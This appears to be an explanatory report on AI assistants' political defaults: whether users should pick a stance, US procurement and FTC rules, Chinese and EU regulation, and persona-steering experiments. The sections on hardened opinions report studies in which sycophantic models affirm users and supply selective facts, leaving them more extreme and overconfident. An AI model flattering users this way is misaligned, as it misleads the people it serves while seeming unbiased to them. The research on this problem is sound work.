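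But the argument from delegation covers only what the assistant writes in the user's name. If the same parent asks what vouchers would cost, a loyal aide gives her the real figure, even when it hurts her case. An assistant with a neutral default can also still write the letter, since both OpenAI and Anthropic let an explicit request override the default. To justify a standing political setting that affects every answer, supporters of user choice have to rely on the argument from freedom.

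A standing setting can also go out of date. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model an assistant that acts on a stored picture of its user's values. Let *V* be the user's values at a given time and *M* the assistant's picture of them. The assistant updates the picture at a learning rate λ:

*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − λ)*M*(*t*) + λ*V*(*t*)

If the user's values keep changing by an amount *v* at each step, the assistant's stored picture of them eventually trails by *v*/λ. With λ at 0.1, it is ten steps behind. The model also assumes that the assistant pulls the user towards this picture, which slows the user's change of mind. The model can produce what the researchers call a trust trap, in which people go on relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even after both have lost touch with changing conditions. The researchers assumed the strengths of these effects, so the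 danger is possible but has not been measured. A political setting that somebody saves once and forgets is the extreme case, with λ at zero, because the picture never updates. For users to keep choosing knowingly, the assistant would have to ask them again from time to time.

### Do agreeable models harden opinions?

An assistant that shares its user's politics may make that user more extreme and more certain. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, others with a version instructed to affirm their views or one instructed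 to question them, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In both experiments, participants rated their position and their certainty before and after the conversation.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points, and the disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points. The ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity. These shifts are small, but they came from one brief conversation, and the experiments do not show whether they fade or accumulate over months of use.

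The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, was designed to find the cause. Some chatbots offered facts, and others only agreed or disagreed. Participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot ended up with more extreme opinions than those who talked to the disagreeable one only when the chatbots supplied facts. Agreement without facts made the conversation more enjoyable but did not make opinions more extreme.

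Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* why selected facts would sway even a careful reasoner. Suppose a user believes hypothesis *h*\*. A sycophantic model supplies examples drawn from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the data expected if the user were right, instead of from the process that actually generates the data. Every example fits, so the user reasonably becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth. When people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers, those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average over three rounds.

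Other studies support this. In experiments before the 2024 American election, voters who talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported their candidate held stronger views afterward, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal quarrels instead of politics. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did, and that a single conversation with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right.

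The main contrary result comes from a UK AI Security Institute study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,711 people researched political topics with GPT-4o. Some used the ordinary model, some a persuasive version, and some a version instructed to support what they already believed. The instructions made no detectable difference to how far people came to believe true statements and reject false ones (estimated effect 0.03, 95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.12).

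This result is reassuring about knowledge but is little evidence on whether people's views harden. The researchers counted a change in extremism only when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale, from agreeing with a statement to disagreeing or the reverse, so they would not have counted a mild supporter of immigration limits who became a fervent one. Both sets of findings can therefore be right, because agreeable chatbots may make people surer of their politics without making them worse informed.

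Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Labeling a stance the user has chosen, for example as a "conservative perspective", would correct that mistake, and a user who knows an answer is partisan can discount it. But the label would not supply the missing facts, and it was selective facts that hardened people's views. The objection therefore still applies to any lens that leaves out inconvenient evidence, though it is much weaker against one that argues from the user's values while reporting the evidence against their side. Researchers have not yet compared the two kinds of lens.

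### Do people still share the same facts?

If everyone picks a partisan assistant, two neighbours arguing over vouchers may no longer agree on what vouchers cost. Kirk and colleagues fear that personalised models could divide people as social media did, into separate groups that trust only what their own side tells them.

He and colleagues came closest to testing this with people who choose their own chatbot. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning news sites, such as The Guardian and MSNBC, and the other searched only right-leaning ones, such as Fox News and Breitbart. A system prompt gave each a matching ideology. Both had to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about them, and rated them again. In the first study, 412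 Americans used both chatbots in turn. In the second, 293 picked one after seeing which outlets each relied on.

Given the choice, 88.8 percent of liberals took the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 percent of conservatives took the right-leaning one. The corrections worked anyway:

| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots assigned | Change in trust, chatbot chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
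| False headline, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The partisan chatbots mostly gave people the same answers. The left-leaning one recognised 88 to 91 percent of true headlines and the right-leaning one 80 to 86 percent, and their rates were closer for false headlines. Partisan framing and shared facts can therefore coexist, at least when the designer makes both chatbots consult the same fact-checkers. The bottom rows of the table show that people also followed the chatbots' mistakes, so a partisan chatbot without this safeguard could spread errors among the people who chose it.

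Tailoring answers to readers need not make their beliefs less accurate. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people in which personalised messages from a model made beliefs more accurate. Choosing the stance also lets users talk with a model that takes the opposing side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that such conversations reduced hostility. In one of its experiments, some Democrats talked for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican, while others debated whether cats or dogs are better. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar benefit when a chatbot with a declared party defied people's expectations of that party, either by disagreeing with its own side or by agreeing with the other.

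Researchers assigned the conversations in both experiments. When He and colleagues let people choose, only about 11 percent of liberals and 36 percent of conservatives picked the other side's chatbot, and those who did may have had reasons other than curiosity. A menu of stances makes it easy to talk to the other side's chatbot, but most people will probably start with their own side's.

### Who draws the limits and writes the lenses

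Serious supporters of user choice want limits on it. Sorensen and colleagues ask for models that people can steer to many attributes "within an acceptable range", which someone has to define. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, in which no lower tier can override a higher one. In the first, the law rules out material such as incitement to genocide. In the second, each company sets limits within the law according to its own ethics, strategy or commercial interests. In the third, users choose freely among what remains.

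Most of the political disputes are about the middle tier. Kirk and colleagues think an "anti-woke" model may be acceptable and a racist or extremist one is not, but they expect companies to disagree about cases in between. One developer might permit far-left and far-right personas while another allows only centrist ones. The line is hard to draw even for their own example of misuse, a model that debates against women's rights on its user's behalf. Many supporters of legal abortion would count a letter calling for a ban as misuse of this kind, while its author would call it ordinary political speech that people should be able to delegate.

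Someone must also define each lens. Hall worries that a company's idea of a conservative or a socialist could easily become a caricature. He suggests that companies work with political groups, let outside organisations publish their own personas, or base each persona on a known politician's writings. Each option shifts that power elsewhere. A party's official persona will leave out its dissenters, and a company that hosts a marketplace of personas has to rank them. A reader of Hall's essay proposed a box where users describe their politics in their own words. That would suit users who are socially progressive but conservative about money, although the model would still interpret their descriptions using what it learned in training.

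Supporters can fairly reply that a neutral default requires the same judgements about which positions to include, and that providers usually make them out of public view, whereas anyone can read a menu of stances and complain about what is missing. But this only shows that user choice is no worse than a neutral default on this point. An informed choice does not help people whose position the provider has left off the menu, and they have the most reason to distrust its default.

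## The case for government rules on ideological defaults

Supporters of government rules start with two problems. Letting users choose a model's political stance does little for people who never change the default, and a company can abandon its promise of neutrality whenever it wants. A handful of companies set the political defaults of AI models that hundreds of millions of people consult. They can change those defaults overnight, as xAI did when Musk disliked one of Grok's answers, and they have no general duty to tell the public. Timoneda pointed out that no outside body checks the political content of what the models write.

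Competition is a weak substitute for such a check. People who dislike a newspaper's politics can see them on the front page and buy another paper. A chatbot's user sees only their own conversation and can't compare it with what the model tells anyone else. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. Governments often regulate products that buyers can't judge for themselves, such as medicines, and a chatbot's political default seems similarly hard to judge.

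This argument supports transparency rules better than neutrality rules. If the problem is hidden power, a government can require companies to publish the instructions they give their models, announce changes and let outsiders test the models. Requiring neutral answers goes further, because an official then has to decide what neutral means. American officials have tried both, mostly through government contracts to buy AI.

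### Executive Order 14319

President Trump made the government's case in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), issued on 23 July 2025. He argued that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, and that ideology built into a model can distort what it tells them. His main target was "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). His three examples were an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, a model that refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and a model that told a user not to "misgender" anyone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples concern pictures, although the order applies to large language models, which it defines as models that answer in natural language.

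Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, so the order works through purchasing. It binds federal agencies, which may buy only language models developed in line with two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
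- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The ban covers only judgements encoded "intentionally", and a model can pick up a lean from its training text or its annotators' habits without anyone intending it. The ban might therefore not cover the leftward defaults that Stray and colleagues measured, though an agency could still hold that such a model is not a "neutral" tool. The exception narrows the ban further, because a user who asks for a speech in favour of school vouchers has prompted the partisan judgement, and a slant that the user can easily look up is arguably accessible.

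Under the order's second principle, disclosing an ideological judgement can also partly substitute for neutrality. The order directed the White House budget office to write guidance that lets vendors be transparent about such judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Where practicable, the guidance was to avoid requiring vendors to disclose model weights, the numbers that training produces. The order has no similar option for truth-seeking, so a vendor cannot comply by documenting false answers.

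This leaves a gap between the two provisions. The exception depends on what the end user can see, but a vendor may send its documents only to the agency's purchasing staff. A clerk at the agency, or a citizen using its public chatbot, could still encounter a political slant disclosed only to the contracting officer.

If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the model. The order gives private citizens no right to sue.

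### The budget office's two levels of disclosure

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to turn the order into instructions, and took about three weeks longer. In December 2025 its director, Russell Vought, sent agencies memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo requires agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them.

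The memo sets two levels of disclosure. At the lower one, every vendor has to supply four things: its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document that summarises training, risks and test scores, guides for users, and a channel for complaints about biased answers. At the higher level, an agency can ask for more if its plans for the model call for it. The list includes:

- the system prompts, particularly on how the model should answer when information is incomplete or open to interpretation
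- the kinds of output that filters block
- the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- any changes made to comply with the regulations of a government other than the US federal one, such as a foreign country or a US state
- any filters, prompts or further training that a reseller has added

Vought let each agency choose the level, noting that public-facing models may need the fuller set. The neutrality principle would matter less for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. But system prompts appear only on the optional list, even though the order lists them first among the documents a vendor could disclose. An agency that asks for the minimum can therefore buy a model without reading the instructions that shape its stance. Vought also set no passing score, so two agencies could disagree about whether a model is neutral after reading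 the same test results.

Vought told agencies to make the relevant terms "material" to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Materiality also increases vendors' legal risk under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

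### Writing neutrality into a contract

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many agencies use, had to turn the principles into terms a company could sign. It went through two drafts in 2026 before issuing a clause.

The first, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and was stricter than the executive order. It repeated the ban on encoding partisan judgements but dropped the exception for judgements that the user prompts or can see. It also barred a model from refusing a request because of its maker's discretionary policies. Since many assistants stay neutral by declining to take sides, a contractor might have found it hard to obey both bans.

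GSA published a second draft on 17 June. The draft removed the term on refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Another firm, Alston & Bird, noted that the ban on partisan judgements now expressly covered training data and system prompts. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists concessions to industry, including a cap on costs and a requirement that the government give written notice and time to fix a problem before terminating for cause.

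GSA announced the final wording on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, as Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* (2026) records. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that most of the neutrality language had gone:

| Term | March draft | June draft | Clause as issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on intentionally encoding partisan judgements | Yes | Yes, including through training data and system prompts | No |
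| Government's own tests for ideological content | Yes, with no duty to disclose the methods | Yes, using undisclosed benchmarks | Yes |
| Right to suspend use of the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage of the contract's value | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

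The contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to put accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which excludes any slant the user asked for. Will (2026) pointed out in a second article, *‘Hallelujah’*, that contractors must still supply documents on the unbiased AI principles when asked, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

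The clause covers companies that sell the government a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and their subcontractors when they handle government data. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. As Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains, a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. It must also tell the government within seven days about a change that materially increases bias in the model's answers. This second requirement comes closest to addressing the complaint about silent changes to defaults, but the notice goes to the government as a customer, not to members of the public who use the same model.

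The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rule, so further changes are likely. Other departments have not followed GSA in dropping the neutrality language. On 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent the military's purchasing offices templates for enforcing both principles. The templates cover which disclosures to request, what to tell bidders and what to write into the contract. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each office adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. Harper describes no penalty beyond those in the contract. A company could therefore sell the same model to two departments at the same time, with one contract explicitly requiring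 ideological neutrality and the other requiring reasonable efforts at accuracy.

### The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory

The purchasing rules don't cover private customers. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed to cover them. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct, and the FTC (2026) suggested that a company may deceive consumers if it distorts a model's answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. The proposal's central premise, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), is that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate outputs. The FTC calls such distortion "steering", a term it applies to training as well as instructions.

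The theory would apply to any company that markets AI to Americans, including one that sells nothing to the government. It doesn't forbid a slant, since the FTC accepts in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. But according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), the company would have to disclose repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that its model puts certain objectives ahead of what users request and expect. A long policy document on a company's website, like OpenAI's Model Spec, might well not meet that standard.

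The proposal also addresses state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs", as Trump directed the FTC to do in December 2025. The FTC singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which originally required companies to avoid outputs that could lead to disparate impacts, meaning worse results for one group even if nobody intended them. The revised version can hold a company liable for discrimination that results from its customers' use of its product. The FTC says a company that alters its model's answers to comply with Colorado's law may still be deceiving consumers, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

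For now the statement has little legal force. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), and it carries no penalty of its own. The FTC would have to bring a case under Section 5, where a first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. Both sitting commissioners voted to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists the proposal as in consultation and has no entries after that date. The FTC has given no date for a final version.

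### China and Europe

China regulates the same defaults but does not claim to be neutral. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

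A Chinese technical standard from 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties. The provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a third list it should answer. This last limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses to discuss China's politics, history and culture at all.

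The European Union's AI Act doesn't require models to give politically neutral answers. It applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include harmful manipulation under the EU's code of practice. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A strong political lean in a very widely used model might count as a systemic risk, but the Act doesn't define how strong the lean would have to be.

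Shortly before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with the established online guides that match voters to parties. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots ranked one of two parties first, either Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom on the right or GreenLeft–Labour on the left, often regardless of the views the researchers had given them. The authority warned people against using chatbots for voting advice and called on providers to prevent such use, but it imposed no fine. It didn't need a theory of neutrality to do this, because a voter whose views match a small centrist party should hear about that party, and a tester can check whether the chatbot names it.

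### Vague standards and unpredictable answers

Companies mainly complain that nobody can tell in advance what would satisfy the American rules. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made this argument in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), its response to the June draft. The group argued that models produce answers probabilistically, so the same prompt can yield different text each time, and no vendor can guarantee all of it. It also argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too unclear to turn into technical measures that would stop users from drawing out a slanted answer. And it said the duty to detect and reduce bias contradicted a neutrality principle that seemed to discourage filtering the model's output.

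Other objections concern who should be responsible for a model, since many contractors resell or build on one that another company trained. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP, 2026) argued that these contractors generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for a third party's probabilistic system and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Three Republican senators had already complained in June that the clause exposed contractors to liability for AI companies that have no direct contract with the government.

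ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, also objected to the secret tests. It warned that undisclosed evaluations, combined with liability for removal costs, would expose companies to arbitrary termination and make small businesses less willing to sell to the government.

GSA conceded much of this. "Reasonable efforts" is a familiar legal standard that doesn't require every answer to be right, and the cap on costs limits the damage if an agency and a contractor disagree. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the removal of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". She told Will the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

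Although a model's outputs are probabilistic, regulators can set a standard by requiring a pass rate over many answers, as China has done, rather than neutrality in every answer. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such rates for their own models. BSA asked GSA to use standardised, publicly documented evaluations, so it objects largely to tests that companies can't see. Hidden tests have an advantage, though, because a company can't train a model to pass questions it doesn't know. An agency could keep that advantage and still be fair by publishing its method and scoring rules while withholding the questions.

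Vagueness is harder to fix. China's standard is testable because the state decides which answers are acceptable. To be as clear, an American agency would have to specify which statements about abortion or race count as ideological. It would then face the constitutional problem that a vague rule postpones.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government more as a regulator than as a buyer. An agency buying a chatbot for its own staff can specify how the chatbot should answer, much as it can tell a printer what to put in a leaflet. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

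The executive order comes close to this limit because it requires agencies to buy only models *developed* according to its principles. Companies usually train one model and sell it to everyone, so a condition on its development can change what private users read. GSA's clause also covers how a contractor designs and trains the model, not only how the contractor configures it. A company could reduce the effect on private users by giving federal customers their own system prompt. The more the rules allow this, the easier they are to defend as ordinary purchasing.

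That defence does not cover the FTC's proposal, which would apply even to companies that sell the government nothing. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objects that the agency has not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that it ignores two Supreme Court decisions. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) gave video games full First Amendment protection, on the principle that free speech rights do not weaken when a new medium appears. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned state laws on how social media platforms moderate content. The majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance, and a rule on political defaults would come close to doing that.

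The FTC can reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, and that its theory lets a company slant its model as long as it discloses the slant. This reply is persuasive when a company advertises an impartial assistant and secretly instructs it to favour one party, but much less so when the company has promised nothing about politics and the FTC infers a promise from what consumers expect. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) adds that the proposal is based on a misunderstanding of how developers build models and what "accurate" means. Preference training always steers a model towards some answers and away from others, so the company had no untouched, accurate version to distort.

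Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's answers are its maker's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a platform might have weaker protection if it left decisions about content to an AI system. A provider that writes down how its model should handle abortion has made the kind of editorial choice the majority protected. A political lean that emerged from training without anyone choosing it is harder to describe as either expression or deception.

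Governments can influence speech without passing a rule. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. Proving coercion is difficult when the government is also a customer. GSA's clause lets an agency suspend a model at any time, and a company that fears losing its federal business may adjust its model before anyone asks. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the wording on accuracy and objectivity still leaves officials some room to try to coerce a vendor. He still thought the final version struck a better balance than the drafts because so little of the original language remained to be misused.

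### Who decides what is neutral

A government that enforces neutrality may come to treat its own views as neutral. The executive order, for example, names one ideology, DEI, and describes it as including critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. It mentions no conservative counterpart. If a user asks why Black and white Americans differ in average wealth, a model that lists discrimination among several causes could look balanced to one official and ideological to another. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Will that she supports evaluating models for bias but worries that "unsolicited ideological content" in GSA's tests could become code for whatever content the government calls ideological.

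The FTC's proposal runs into this problem over discrimination. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that companies could break the law by training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. Suppose a model that ranks job applicants marks women down because it learned from a company's past hiring. Correcting it could help it predict who would do the job well, but would also serve a social aim that the developer may not have advertised. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accuses the FTC of wrongly treating any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the agency to withdraw the statement. EFF did too, and Noble and Tsukayama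 (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

Supporters of regulation can answer that without government rules, companies define neutrality, and voters can't remove a company. An elected government at least has to publish its rules, take comments and defend itself in court, and GSA's retreat after two rounds of comments shows that this process can work. But elections can also give the other party control of the rules. An administration that disliked its opponents' views on immigration could keep the wording of the neutrality principle and replace "DEI" with its own example.

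Officials could give up some of this discretion by borrowing a definition from outside government. Under the equal-approval test that Stray and colleagues used, readers on both sides would judge the answers, and an agency would only run the survey. None of the American rules does this. A duty to publish system prompts and announce changes would leave officials even less discretion, because an agency can check whether a company has published a prompt without deciding whether the prompt is ideological. But it would do nothing about a lean that comes from training, because published prompts don't reveal it.

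## How far explicit instructions move political answers

A paragraph of instructions can move a recent model's questionnaire answers most of the way across the political spectrum. The best evidence is the experiment that Bućan and colleagues ran from 19 to 21 May 2026. Other researchers have found models that hardly moved, but they used different models, instructions and answer options.

### Twelve personas on seven models

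Bućan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They replaced each model's system prompt with a 70- to 250-word description of a political character, addressed to the model ("You believe..."). The twelve characters covered four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths. The mildest characters hedged their views. The most extreme economic leftist regarded all wealth as structural theft, and the most extreme authoritarian saw people as dangerous and sinful. The researchers also ran each model without a character to record its default. Each model answered the 70 statements ten times under each of the 13 conditions, which gave 63,700 answers.

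The persona explained 88 percent of the variance in economic scores and 93 percent in social scores. Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is: it is the average squared distance from the mean. To "explain" part of it is to say how much of the spread comes from one cause. Suppose two models answer under two personas, on a scale where 100 is fully left-wing:

| | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona |
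|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 |
| Model B | 86 | 6 |

The overall mean is 48. The averages for the two personas, 88 and 8, each lie 40 points from it, so the persona contributes 40², or 1,600, to the variance. The averages for the two models, 50 and 46, each lie 2 points from it, so the model contributes 2², or 4. The persona therefore explains 99.8 percent of the variance (1,600 of 1,604).

A tester can raise the share of the variation in scores that the persona explains by choosing more extreme personas. If milder personas had produced scores of 50 and 42 for model A and 46 and 38 for model B, the persona would explain only 80 percent of the variation, although the models would still differ by 4 points. Bućan and colleagues wrote their personas to span the political spectrum, and they acknowledge that this partly guarantees a high share.

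The choice of model explained 2.5 percent of the economic variance and 0.7 percent of the social variance. Extreme personas, if anything, shrink these figures, since the shares have to add up to 100 percent. The figures are still informative, because a model whose answers stayed the same across personas would have changed them. Replacing model B with one that scores 70 under both personas would lower the persona's share to 44 percent and raise the model's to 11 percent. The other 44 percent would be interaction, meaning that the models respond differently to the same persona. In the real data, interaction was 8 percent on the economic axis and 5 percent on the social axis, so none of the seven models kept the same answers across personas.

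The models' defaults differed despite the low figure. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max Preview chose "neutral" for 82 percent of the statements and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite for 6 percent. Under a persona, these differences mattered much less. Displacement is the distance between a model's default score and its score under an instruction. Averaged over all twelve personas, it ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek to 33 for Kimi and Qwen. The margins of error overlap too much for an exact ranking.

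A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek's score by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four extreme personas, so the length of the instructions did not cause the larger shifts.

### The opposite result from the same questionnaire

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave seven models three political questionnaires, including 8Values, the 70-item test that Bućan and colleagues used. On every axis they reported, the choice of model explained at least 90 percent of the variance and the wording of the prompt explained less than 2 percent. On the 8Values economic axis, the figures were 98.1 percent and 0.4 percent.

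Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the sentence that asks for an answer, using ten equivalent versions, and did not tell the models to take a side. They left the questionnaire statements unchanged because rewording a standard test can change what it measures. Without personas to shift the scores, most of the remaining spread was bound to come from differences between models. The two experiments are compatible because a model's default stance can stay stable when people reword the request slightly and still change when someone tells the model what to believe.

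Other studies have found that wording matters more. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, report that prompt phrasing can significantly change scores on both the Political Compass and 8Values. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports significant effects of language, phrasing and answer format for most models. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a significant effect, but the effect can still account for very little of the variance.

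Rewording the political question itself can shift answers more. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on disputed issues in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, swapping politically loaded terms while keeping the substance of each question the same. For example, one version might say "estate tax" and the other "death tax". The swap reversed the side the model took in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for closed ones. A user could steer a model this way without meaning to, but the effect is far smaller than that of a persona.

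### Moving further and ending closer

Several studies have reported that models are easier to steer to the right than to the left, but this result depends on how steering is measured. For example, on a scale from 0 (fully right-wing) to 100 (fully left-wing), a model with a default score of 65 might move 27 points to 92 with a left-wing persona and 54 points to 11 with a right-wing persona. Measured by displacement, the right-wing instruction had twice the effect. But the left-wing persona brought the model within 8 points of the left end of the scale, while the right-wing persona brought it within 11 points of the right end. Measured by final position, the model therefore followed the left-wing instruction slightly more fully. It moved further to the right because its default score was further from that end.

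Bućan and colleagues measured both quantities for the four extreme personas. The figures below are averages over the seven models, in points on 100-point scales:

| Extreme persona | Displacement from default | Remaining distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

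On economics, the ranking reverses as in the invented example. The right-wing persona moved the models further, but the left-wing one brought them closer to its target, because all of them except Grok 4.3 started on the economic left. On social questions, the authoritarian persona both moved the models further and left them closer to the extreme, so the ranking stays the same.

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the models' starting points rather than to greater obedience in one direction. That fits the economic results but not all of the social ones. The libertarian and authoritarian personas most directly address the questionnaire's separate government axis, which runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100. The average default score on it was about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered the score by 50 points, about 89 percent of the distance to 0, while the libertarian persona raised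 it by 29 points, about two-thirds of the distance to 100. These proportions already account for the starting point, so something else must explain the difference. Models may take on authoritarian views more completely, or the questionnaire may make its libertarian end harder to reach.

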